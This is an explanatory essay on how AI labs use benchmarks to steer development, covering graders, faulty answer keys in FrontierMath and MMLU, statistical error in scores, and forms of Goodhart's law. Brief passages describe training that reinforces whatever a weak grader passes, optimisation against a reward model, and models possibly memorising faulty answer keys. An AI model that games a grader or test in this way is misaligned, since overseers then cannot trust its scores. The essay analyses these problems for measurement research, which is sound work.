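# Benchmarks as guides for frontier AI development, and how they mislead labs

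## What benchmarks are and how labs use them to steer development

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems or bugs to fix in computer programs, and the result is usually one number per model. Benchmarks are one kind of evaluation, or eval, a term that covers any test of a model, including a review by experts or a trial with users. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, publish benchmark scores in their announcements. They also use benchmarks much earlier and less publicly, to choose training data, compare methods and decide what to work on.

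### One test item

Suppose a website's login page lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. A benchmark item about this fault gives the model the site's code and a short description of the problem. It also includes tests that the model never sees, one of which tries to log in with an empty password and passes only if the site refuses. The tests run after the model has finished editing the code, and the answer counts as correct if they all pass. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, works through a similar example. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that labs quoted widely in 2025, takes its items from real bug reports on popular Python projects. A solution must make the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before.

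The grader determines whether an answer is correct. In the login item it is a program, but for a legal memo it might be a second model with a marking scheme, or a person. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the instructions and the tools for opening and editing files, and ends the attempt when time runs out. A language model on its own only produces text, so a score on a task that requires these tools always reflects both the model and the harness.

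Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research. One of the company's researchers then found problems with the benchmark. The grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

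The score itself is simple arithmetic. If $s_i$ is 1 when the model passes item $i$ and 0 when it fails, the score on $N$ items is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i .$$

A benchmark score supports narrower conclusions than people tend to assume. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, by the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), treats a score as an estimate of how the model would do on new items from the same source. The estimate is sound if the items played no part in building the model, are independent draws from one population, and are numerous enough. Any broader claim, such as that the model is a good programmer, needs further assumptions. Models also vary from one attempt to the next. A model that passes an item 75% of the time will pass it three times in a row only about 42% of the time, so the same model can score very differently depending on whether a benchmark requires one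 success or consistent success.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Labs train a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Software cuts a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its pretraining loss is

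$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Training nudges the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, in whatever direction lowers $L$, and the lab then checks $L$ on text that the model has not seen. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of about 0.69; at 0.1 the loss would be about 2.30. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, $e^{L}$, which comes to 2 and 10 in these two cases, as if the model were guessing among two or ten equally likely tokens.

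Language models train on text that nobody has to label by hand, so the training set can be enormous. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, computer scientist Moritz Hardt points out that this changed testing. Older benchmarks came with their own training data, and every competing model learned from the same examples. When a model has trained on much of the internet, the people who run the test neither know nor control what was in its training data.

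A pretrained model continues text fluently but is poor at completing tasks. Labs usually train it briefly to imitate worked examples, then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the lab adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. An RL environment has the same parts as a benchmark: tasks and a grader. Suppose the model tries the login repair eight times and the grader passes two of the attempts. The training algorithm changes the parameters so that the steps in those two become more probable and the steps in the other six less so. A simple version weights each attempt by its score minus the group's average, here $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ for a pass and $-0.25$ for a failure. This process repeats over thousands of tasks.

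The algorithm updates the model using only the grader's result, so if a weak test passes a bad repair, training reinforces it just as it would a good one. A grading error in a benchmark produces a wrong score, but in an RL environment it changes what the model learns.

### The decisions that scores inform

Full-scale pretraining costs too much to repeat for every idea, so labs train small models on different data mixtures or with different methods and compare their scores. They then have to infer from these scores which recipe will make the better large model. Image researchers worked this way long before language models became dominant. They tried out designs on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and scaled up the promising ones to the far larger ImageNet. According to Hardt, later checks found that the two benchmarks rank popular models in largely the same order, although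 accuracy does not carry over from one dataset to the other. This is decent evidence that CIFAR-10 results can predict which model will do better on ImageNet, but very little evidence that they can predict its accuracy. Hardt also doubts that the rankings of language models are as stable.

Labs also use benchmarks to choose RL environments. A model that trains on an environment will nearly always get better at it, so the lab wants to know whether the training also helps with other work. It can train one copy of the model with the environment and one without, then compare them on benchmarks that neither copy trained on. A gain means that the skill carried over to those benchmarks, though not necessarily further. If the benchmark tasks closely resemble the training tasks, a gain is weak evidence that the skill carried over at all.

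During a long training run the lab also saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, and has to decide which to keep. It needs to know whether the latest checkpoint is better than earlier ones and whether anything has got worse. Anthropic recommends a separate set of tests for each question. Hard tests that the model mostly fails can detect improvement, and easy tests with a pass rate near 100% can detect regressions, because any drop means that something broke. A single overall score is a poor substitute. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) warn that developers working on a coding system's harness can see a combined score move by a few percentage points and have no idea why. A checkpoint's overall score has the same limitation, so someone has to read the model's attempts to find out what changed.

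When a lab uses a benchmark to set research goals, it picks the test first and then works to raise the score. Anthropic advises teams to build evals for abilities that their product does not have yet, so that engineers have "a hill to climb" and can see at once which of those abilities a new model makes possible. The lab also wants to know which abilities are worth pursuing, but a low score shows only that the model fails at these tasks today. A lab cannot decide whether to pursue mathematics or office work, for example, from its scores on either.

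Finally, labs use benchmarks when they release a model. The company's staff want to know whether the new model is good enough to replace the old one, and customers and investors want to know whether it beats the competition. They can answer these questions from a published score only for the tasks in the benchmark, but companies still give the scores great weight. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent an estimated several hundred thousand dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles. Hardt observes that technology executives tell shareholders their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions.

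### Why labs rely on them

Labs rely heavily on benchmarks, even though each score establishes little, mostly because the alternatives are slow. Automatic tests give quick, repeatable results and can be run after every change to the code. Anthropic regards expert judgement as the gold standard but says that it is expensive and slow, and that reviewers disagree. Trials that split real users between two versions need days or weeks to show a difference. Without automatic tests, Anthropic says, a team that hears from users that the product "feels worse" can do little except guess.

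The difference in cost is extreme for long tasks. METR, a research group in Berkeley, rates models by how long the tasks they can complete take a human programmer, so it has to pay programmers to do the tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, the human baseline alone for a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. This estimate assumes that a good programmer would leave a job for a month to do it. When the output is a strategy or a design, people may also disagree about whether anyone did the task well.

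Cheap tests also allow comparison, since rival labs can run the same tasks. But keeping tests cheap favours tasks that Lee describes as well-defined, self-contained and easily verified, and much of what people do at work has none of these qualities.

### Two benchmarks that redirected a field

Quanta Magazine's interview with Hardt, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), opens with two cases in which a benchmark changed the course of AI research. The earlier one is a 1987 speech recognition test by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

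*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes DARPA's speech recognition contests in detail. Speech recognition had been short of money since 1969, when John Pierce of Bell Labs compared its attractions to those of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 a DARPA programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed a contest in which teams would transcribe recordings they had not heard before. The most accurate team would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. A colleague, Charles Wayne, ran the first round in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns patterns from data and that theory-minded linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical system won narrowly that year and decisively the next, against a larger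 field.

The narrow win deserves less weight than it has in the story, because the two teams took different tests in March 1987, according to Pallett's official notes, *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*. BBN reported results on 100 sentences from four speakers, using technology fitted to the individual speaker. Carnegie Mellon reported about a month later on another 100 sentences, from ten speakers. The teams also hadn't agreed on scoring software. By June 1988 the organisers had chosen one set of 300 sentences for every kind of system and sent out standard software, so the second year's result is much better evidence.

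Koch and Peterson write that the "AI winter", a long period of little interest and little funding, came from the failure of earlier systems to live up to their promises, and that the benchmark was DARPA's way out of it. Quanta Magazine writes instead that the poor showing of conventional AI in 1987 helped to bring on the winter. For speech, at least, the dates support Koch and Peterson, because the field had already lost its funding when Sears designed the contest. Speech researchers who had complained about two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. The format spread to other branches of AI, and a record score eventually became almost a requirement for publishing in the leading venues.

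The later case is ImageNet, whose annual contest gave entrants about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories to learn from and new ones to classify. An entry could name five categories per photograph and made an error if none matched the label. The winners in 2010 and 2011 relied on hand-designed visual features. In 2012 a University of Toronto team entered a neural network with 60 million parameters that had learned its own features from the photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Most vision researchers had thought such an approach hopeless. The team recalls that a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, on the grounds that a neural network offers no insight into how to design a vision system.

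Opinion changed within a year. The organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), reports that 24 teams took part in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and that the vast majority of the new entries used networks of the same type. The researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that without benchmarks like this one, the community might have taken many more years to accept the method. That seems plausible, though nobody can test it. ImageNet also supplied enough labelled pictures to train a network of that size, so the influence of the score is hard to separate from that of the data.

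### Misjudging a model and choosing the wrong goal

DARPA measured the share of words that a program transcribed correctly. People knew the measure was crude. It did not account for meaning, and it gave trivial words the same weight as crucial ones. It could still show which of two approaches transcribed more words correctly. It also determined what speech researchers would spend the following years improving, and it could have been a poor guide for that even if every count was perfect.

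A lab can go wrong in the same two ways. It can misjudge a model, believing it to be better or worse than it is. The 42% score on CORE-Bench was one such error. Qodo, a code review company that Anthropic mentions, made another when it at first saw little improvement in Claude Opus 4.5, because its tests used short coding problems and the model had improved on longer ones. Better graders, more items or harder tasks can correct such errors.

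A lab can also choose the wrong goal and work hard at something that matters less than it supposes, even if the score is accurate. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, complain that whole fields treat a few influential benchmarks as measures of progress towards general ability, which a finite set of particular tasks cannot represent. The mistake can also be much smaller. Anthropic warns that a team which tests only whether its assistant searches the web when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything. The team also needs to test questions that the assistant should answer from memory. A more careful grader would not help, because every pass on the original test would be genuine.

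Misjudging a model and choosing the wrong goal can each lead to the other. A lab that sees a misleadingly high score may conclude that a problem is solved and move its researchers to other work. Working to raise a score also tends to make it a worse measure, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. A lab can check whether it has misjudged a model by looking more closely at the test, but to check whether it has chosen the wrong goal, it has to look at what people want the model for.

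## What a test leaves out, and how faulty answers and chance distort its scores

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and people often take a high score as a sign that a model can do science. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes its origin. Experts wrote the 448 questions of the parent benchmark, GPQA, and tried to make them impossible to look up. Experts in a question's field got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with web access and more than half an hour per question. The Diamond set keeps questions that the experts agreed on and most of the people from other fields missed. Random guessing earns 25%, and GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark was new. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists three models at about 95% on 1 September 2026, and Vals AI has stopped running the test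 on new releases.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures, and it determines whether such a score is evidence of skill at doing science. Psychologists developed the idea for traits like personality, which nobody can observe directly. Validity is a property of the claim people base on a score more than of the test itself. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge that GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, is a generally valid measure of school mathematics, but they are less comfortable when people treat the result as a measure of "logical reasoning". Similarly, 95% on GPQA Diamond is good evidence that a model can answer short, hard questions about established science, but much weaker evidence that it can do research.

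### Coverage, scoring and shortcuts

The test is weak partly because it leaves out much of a scientist's work. A scientist has to choose a problem, design an experiment, notice that an instrument has drifted and decide whether an odd result is worth another month of work. The 198 questions test none of this, so a model could be hopeless at all of it and still score 95%. Gaps in coverage can be hard to spot. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score would not predict how well it does on similar problems with larger numbers, where language models struggle.

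A scoring rule can also ignore part of what makes an answer good. The GPQA grader compares the model's chosen letter with the answer key. A model that reaches option B by bad reasoning therefore gets the same mark as one that derives it, though a laboratory colleague would care about the difference. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, has the same limitation. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and gets one point if the answer is correct. The model is also told to explain its reasoning, but it gets no points for the explanation. Adding more problems would not fix this, because someone would have to grade the reasoning.

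Shortcuts earn the mark without the ability. The simplest is guessing. If a model knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of four-option questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

$$S = k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

A score of 90% then corresponds to knowing about 87% of the answers, but a score of 40% corresponds to knowing only 20%. A subtler shortcut is to eliminate wrong options. A GPQA co-author, writing on an NYU site, quotes an expert checker who got a quantum computing question wrong through a careless mistake. The checker saw afterwards that a solver could skip the long calculation by testing each option against two mathematical conditions and ruling out those that failed. Doing this requires knowledge of physics, so the solver deserves credit, but laboratory problems don't come with four candidate answers, one of which is guaranteed to be right.

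Psychologists look for such weaknesses partly by checking how a test's scores correlate with scores on other tests. The correlation should be stronger with tests of the same ability than with tests of different abilities. For GPQA Diamond, the most useful comparison would be with graded research projects. Agreement with a second multiple-choice science exam would prove little, since a model that is merely good at exams would do well on both.

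### How benchmark designers handle validity

Bean and colleagues reviewed how often benchmark makers deal with these problems. They searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model screened out most of these. Twenty-nine expert reviewers checked the remaining 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

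| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines the ability it sets out to test | 78.2% |
| The tasks are complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| All items come from whatever data was readily available | 12.3% |
| The grader relies at least partly on an exact match with a key | 81.3% |
| The paper gives evidence that the test is valid | 53.4% |
| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

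Of the definitions the papers did give, the reviewers considered 47.8% contested. This can cause trouble for a lab trying to improve "reasoning" or "intelligence", because two tests with the same label may measure different things. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) cites a collection of some seventy definitions of intelligence and argues that experts who disagree about whether language models are intelligent are often looking at different parts of intelligence.

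Some of these counts are more reliable than others, because it is easy to check whether a paper contains a statistical test but reviewers may disagree on whether a definition is contested. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample also leaves out labs' internal tests and benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which could be better or worse. Still, the small share of real-world tasks and the large share of exact-match grading are patterns across a whole research literature, which labs draw on for many of their public tests.

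### Faulty answer keys

A test can cover the right ability and still contain wrong answers. FrontierMath did, even though expert mathematicians wrote and checked it. Epoch AI, a research institute, built the first version with funding from OpenAI. It had 350 problems, 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in the harder Tier 4. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* (2026) that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After people had also reviewed the problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the set. Epoch AI puts the error rate at 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% for Tier 4.

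If a fraction $e$ of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly loses those marks, and its highest honest score is

$$S_{\max} = 1 - e.$$

The maximum score on the old FrontierMath is 57% in Tiers 1 to 3 and 60% in Tier 4. Epoch AI rescales old scores in its combined index so that these maximums count as 100%. An old score of 40% in Tiers 1 to 3 becomes about 70%.

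Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% in Tier 4 of the corrected version of FrontierMath, far more than a model could have scored under the old answer key by solving the problems correctly. Before anyone knew about the errors, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* used repeated runs of GPT-5 and other models to estimate how many problems they could ever solve between them. Faulty answers probably account for a good part of the problems that seemed out of reach, which a lab would naturally have taken for mathematics that its models could not yet do. The errors made the scores a poor guide to how much progress was left to make, but they hardly changed the order of the models, so the scores were still useful for telling which model was ahead.

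MMLU, the set of college-level questions whose scores executives quoted to shareholders, has a lower and better-documented error rate. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of the full set is faulty, based on 14 experts' checks of 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects. The errors are concentrated in certain subjects. In virology, 57% of the questions checked had something wrong with them, and the key gave a wrong answer for about a third. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that does not appear anywhere. The highest legitimate score is therefore a little over 93%, or about 95% if a model also gets credit for a quarter of the faulty questions by luck. Lee notes that frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and that companies have stopped reporting the result.

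Gema and colleagues also argue that the errors change which model ranks first. In their most dramatic example, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place in virology to joint first once they removed the faulty questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 43 sound virology questions remained, and a single question separated the joint leaders, at 93%, from the models in fifth place, at 91%. The first ranking also included many more models than the second, which had ten.

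A score above the cap is a warning sign. In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found that some models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, and suggest that the models may have memorised the answers. GPQA's author offers a more innocent explanation. Many mistakes are predictable, such as typing errors or common misconceptions, and a strong model may work out which answer the question writer had in mind. This skill is useful, but it differs from answering science questions correctly.

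GPQA Diamond may have reached this point. labindex, a site that compiles facts about benchmarks, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the 198 questions, or roughly 16, may be invalid. A model that scores 95.45% misses only nine questions, so it must have matched the answer key on at least seven of the 16 doubtful ones. Guessing would match about four. This is a mild warning at most, because the 8% estimate is uncertain and a competent reader can often answer a flawed question anyway.

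Automated graders also introduce errors, as when one wrongly rejected the answer "96.12" on CORE-Bench. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken. The company had earlier found similar problems in SWE-bench Verified, and it acknowledges that such flaws can affect research priorities.

Checking every item by hand is expensive. GPQA cost about $120,000, not counting its author's salary, and took around two hours of expert time per question, yet it still has mistakes. A cheaper method is to send experts only the questions with a strange pattern of results, such as those that weak models pass and strong ones fail. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* reports that, across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions flagged this way were flawed. But *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang,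 2025) cautions that when a model's answers vary a lot between attempts, a strange pattern may be due to chance.

### How much of a score is chance

Suppose that the key is perfect, and that the questions are a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. Let $p$ be the probability that the model passes a question picked at random from that pool. Its result $s$ on one question is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Since $s^2 = s$, the variance of $s$ is

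$$E[s^2] - (E[s])^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The variances of independent results add up, so the number of passes on $n$ questions has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the number of passes by $n$ to get the score divides the variance by $n^2$. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and $p$, is the square root of what remains:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a model that gets 90% on 198 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 198} \approx 0.021$, or 2.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, or about 4 points. If a lab measures two such models independently, the variances of their scores add, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2} \times 2.1 \approx 3.0$ points, and the interval is about plus or minus 6. Models at 92% and 88% could therefore well be equally good. The first two models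 on the Vals AI list are a quarter of a point apart, which is half a question.

Halving the chance error in a score takes four times as many questions, and measuring a 90% score to within one point takes about 3,500. Labs' charts can also make a result look more certain than it is. According to Stats for Evals' *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, companies that draw error bars at all nearly always show one standard error. A reader who takes these for 95% intervals will think the measurement is about twice as precise as it is.

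The formula also understates the error when questions are related. MGSM, a multilingual mathematics benchmark, has 2,500 questions, but they consist of only 250 problems, each repeated in several languages. A model that cannot solve a problem in French will probably fail it in German. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that, for Anthropic's models, allowing for the repeated problems nearly doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the error tripled.

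Chance affects a score through the choice of questions and through the model's answers, since a model may pass a question today and fail it tomorrow. A lab can reduce the variation in answers by running every question several times and averaging the results. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. Miller calculates the benefit for a test of 198 questions whose difficulty ranges evenly from impossible to trivial. With one attempt per question, two models have to differ by 13.2 points for the test to detect the difference four times out of five. With ten attempts, the required difference falls to 7.5 points. More attempts can never reduce it to zero, because the sample of questions remains the same.

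### Comparing models question by question

The interval of plus or minus 6 points applies when all one knows is two totals. A lab that has tested both models on the same questions knows more, and Miller recommends that it use the difference on each question. If $d_i$ is model A's result on question $i$ minus model B's, then $d_i$ is 0 wherever both pass or both fail, and the standard error of the average difference $\bar d$ is

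$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

Suppose model A passes 182 of the 198 questions and model B passes 174, a difference of 4 points. If the lab treats the scores as separate measurements, the margin of error on that difference is plus or minus 5.9 points, so the lead could be luck. But if the lab compares the results question by question and they differ on only 12 questions, with A alone passing ten and B alone passing two, the margin shrinks to plus or minus 3.4 points and the lead is probably real. If the results differed on 24 questions, split 16 to 8, the totals would be the same, but the margin would be plus or minus 4.8 points and the lead could still be luck. Comparing question by question removes the part of the error that comes from some questions being harder than others for both models, so it helps most when the same questions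 are hard for both.

Wang, a researcher at Meta, compared large numbers of language models on many benchmarks and found that models with similar scores tend to pass and fail the same questions. As a rule of thumb, when two models are compared question by question, the standard error of this paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. For two models at 90% on GPQA Diamond, the margin of error on the difference would be plus or minus 4 points instead of 6. Averaging over repeated attempts reduces the margin further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an ordinary comparison can distinguish two models scoring around 50% only if their scores differ by at least 12 points. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

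This matters most during development, when labs compare training runs that differ only slightly. Wang compares two runs from the same checkpoint on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task and separate error bars, the results did not show which run was better. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, still short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Wang then averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, which required no extra training. The paired difference rose to 3.5 standard errors, which chance would very rarely produce.

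### Errors that more testing does not remove

A lab seldom relies on one benchmark, and this protects it from chance quite well. Suppose that it compares two models on $m$ tests, each with an independent random error of typical size $\sigma$, and that all of the tests also favour one of the models by the same amount $b$. The typical error of the average difference is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}}.$$

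If $\sigma$ and $b$ are both 3 points, a single test is off by about 4.2 points. With 25 tests, the random part falls to 0.6 points and the error bar narrows, but it is centered on the wrong value, and the total error is still about 3.1 points.

A flaw that lowers every model's score by the same amount does not contribute to $b$, since it cancels when the lab subtracts one score from the other. Roughly this happened with FrontierMath, where faulty answer keys lowered all the scores but didn't change the ranking. A flaw becomes dangerous when it helps one model more than another. A lab might have two training recipes, one that makes its model better at exam questions and another that makes it better at long, untidy research projects. The first recipe will score higher on every multiple-choice science test, and on most tests with short tasks and a single correct answer. Fixing every key, running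 each question 16 times and pairing all the comparisons will only make the lab more confident in the first recipe, even though the second produces a model that is better at research.

Labs should worry about this error more than the others described here, because it can occur when a result has all the usual signs of reliability, such as agreement between tests and small error bars. The counts by Bean and colleagues suggest that the worry is realistic, since many benchmarks grade by exact match and few use complete real-world tasks. A dozen graded research projects would be a very noisy test, with a standard error of about 14 points for a model that passes half of them. They could detect only a large difference between the two recipes, but the lab could not detect that difference with any number of additional exams.

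## Why a score becomes a worse guide once it is a target

A lab that tests fifty training runs and keeps the highest scorer gets more error from the test than a lab that tests one model, because a run can score highest through luck as well as ability. If the lab then spends months raising the score, it will also adopt changes that raise the score without improving the model.

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, credit the better-known version to Strathern: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Goodhart's law describes a tendency and doesn't specify how much worse the measure gets. DARPA's speech teams pursued a crude word count for years, and their systems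 did get better at transcribing. A lab therefore needs to know how, and how quickly, a score loses its value.

### Four forms of the law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which pursuing a measure can make it stop tracking the goal. In the regressional form, the measure is imperfect from the start, so selecting for it also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players tend to be better, but the tallest is unlikely to be the best. Similarly, the model from the highest-scoring of the fifty training runs is probably less capable than its score suggests.

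In the extremal form, the measure works well over the usual range and fails at the extremes, like a wind gauge that reads too low in a hurricane. GPQA Diamond may be an example. Between 40% and 80%, a higher score mostly reflects more knowledge of science. Near the top, a model has already answered almost all the sound questions, and nearly all the marks left are for questions with a doubtful answer key. The last few points therefore reflect little about its knowledge of science.

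The causal form occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so length correlates with quality. But if a lab trains its model to write longer answers, they don't become more informative. A benchmark whose grader favours long answers would then give the model a higher score even though its answers were no better.

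The adversarial form needs a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A lab could create the same incentive by paying an outside supplier of RL environments according to how much the environments improve a benchmark score. The supplier's easiest way to earn more would be to sell tasks that closely resemble those in the benchmark.

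A lab has to know which form of the problem it faces, because the remedies differ. Adding questions to a test, for instance, reduces the luck in the winner's score but does not stop a supplier from copying the test.

### How much of a lead is ability

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that each candidate's score $S$ is the sum of its ability $A$, in points on the test, and an error $E$:

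$$S = A + E.$$

Suppose also that ability and error are independent and normally distributed, and that the error averages zero. The best prediction of ability from score is then a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of $A$ and $S$ divided by the variance of $S$. Since $E$ is independent of $A$, the covariance is just the variance of $A$. The expected gain in ability per point of score is therefore

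$$\beta = \frac{\operatorname{var}(A)}{\operatorname{var}(A)+\operatorname{var}(E)}.$$

The table applies this to three groups of candidates that take the same test, whose error has a standard deviation of 1. The last column gives the chance that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen candidates is really the better one. For normal distributions, this chance is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\sqrt{\beta})/\pi$.

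| Standard deviation of ability | Expected ability per point of score | Chance that the higher scorer is better |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 65% |

The test is equally accurate in all three rows, and only the candidates differ. Early in a project, they might include some very bad ideas, which are easy to eliminate with the test. The remaining candidates are more alike, so the same amount of luck now accounts for most of the differences in their scores, which makes them hard to rank. On GPQA Diamond, the chance error for a model scoring near 90% is about 2 points. If the true abilities of the leading models vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, a one-point lead in score corresponds to an expected advantage in true ability of a fifth of a point.

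Picking the top scorer from many candidates widens the gap between score and ability. If a lab picks the top scorer out of 100 candidates like those in the bottom row, the winner will score about 2.8 above the average, but only about 0.56 of that will be ability and the other 2.2 will be luck. With a perfect test, the lab could have picked a candidate whose ability was 1.25 above the average.

*Embedded Agency* describes the regressional form as seemingly the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. In this model, that means multiplying each candidate's lead over the average by $\beta$. The correction gives the lab a realistic estimate of its gain. But it shrinks every lead by the same proportion, so the lab would still pick the same candidate. To pick better, the lab needs a test with less error.

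### When large errors are rare but possible

In this model, selecting from more candidates is wasteful but never harmful. The top scorer among 1,000 candidates is better on average than the top scorer among 100. This result depends on the errors following a normal distribution, in which an upward error of five standard deviations occurs only about once in 3.5 million tries. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values far more often.

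In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that how badly a measure fails as people optimise it depends on the tails of its error, the gap between the measure and the true goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, and strong when it does harm, which can happen if the error is long-tailed.

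An invented example shows how this could happen to a lab. Ability and ordinary error both have a standard deviation of 1, as in the middle row of the table. Each candidate also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of benefiting from a grader fault that adds 10 points to its score, whatever its ability. If the lab picks the top scorer out of 10 candidates, the fault will hardly ever matter, and the winner's expected ability is 1.1 above the average. With 100 candidates, it rises to 1.6. With 1,000, it drops to about 1.0, because there is a 63% chance that the fault helps at least one candidate, and a candidate it helps will then win. Testing 1,000 candidates instead of 100 therefore gives the lab a higher score but, on average, a worse model.

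The example assumes that good and bad candidates are equally likely to benefit from the fault, which may not be true in practice because finding a fault can take skill. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the mathematics to errors that depend on the goal. In either case, a lab should be most suspicious of a score far above the rest, and should read that candidate's answers before trusting the score.

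### Using the same questions many times

Luck in the choice of questions also accumulates when a lab reuses a test. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, give the standard result. If a lab fixes $k$ candidates before seeing any scores and tests them all on the same $n$ questions, the largest gap between a candidate's score and its true pass rate is of the order of

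$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}}.$$

For 1,000 candidates and 500 questions, this is $\sqrt{6.91/500} \approx 0.118$, or about 12 points. The formula gives only a rough scale because it leaves out a constant. If the candidates' errors are independent and each candidate would pass half of all such questions, a direct calculation puts the winner's score about 7 points too high, which is still more than many of the differences labs care about. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. A million candidates instead of 1,000 would increase it by only about 40%.

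The bias can grow much faster when each new candidate depends on earlier scores, as it does whenever researchers look at last week's results before deciding what to try next. In the worst case, it is of the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ candidates and $n$ questions. With 100 candidates and 500 questions, that is about 45 points, compared with about 10 for candidates fixed in advance.

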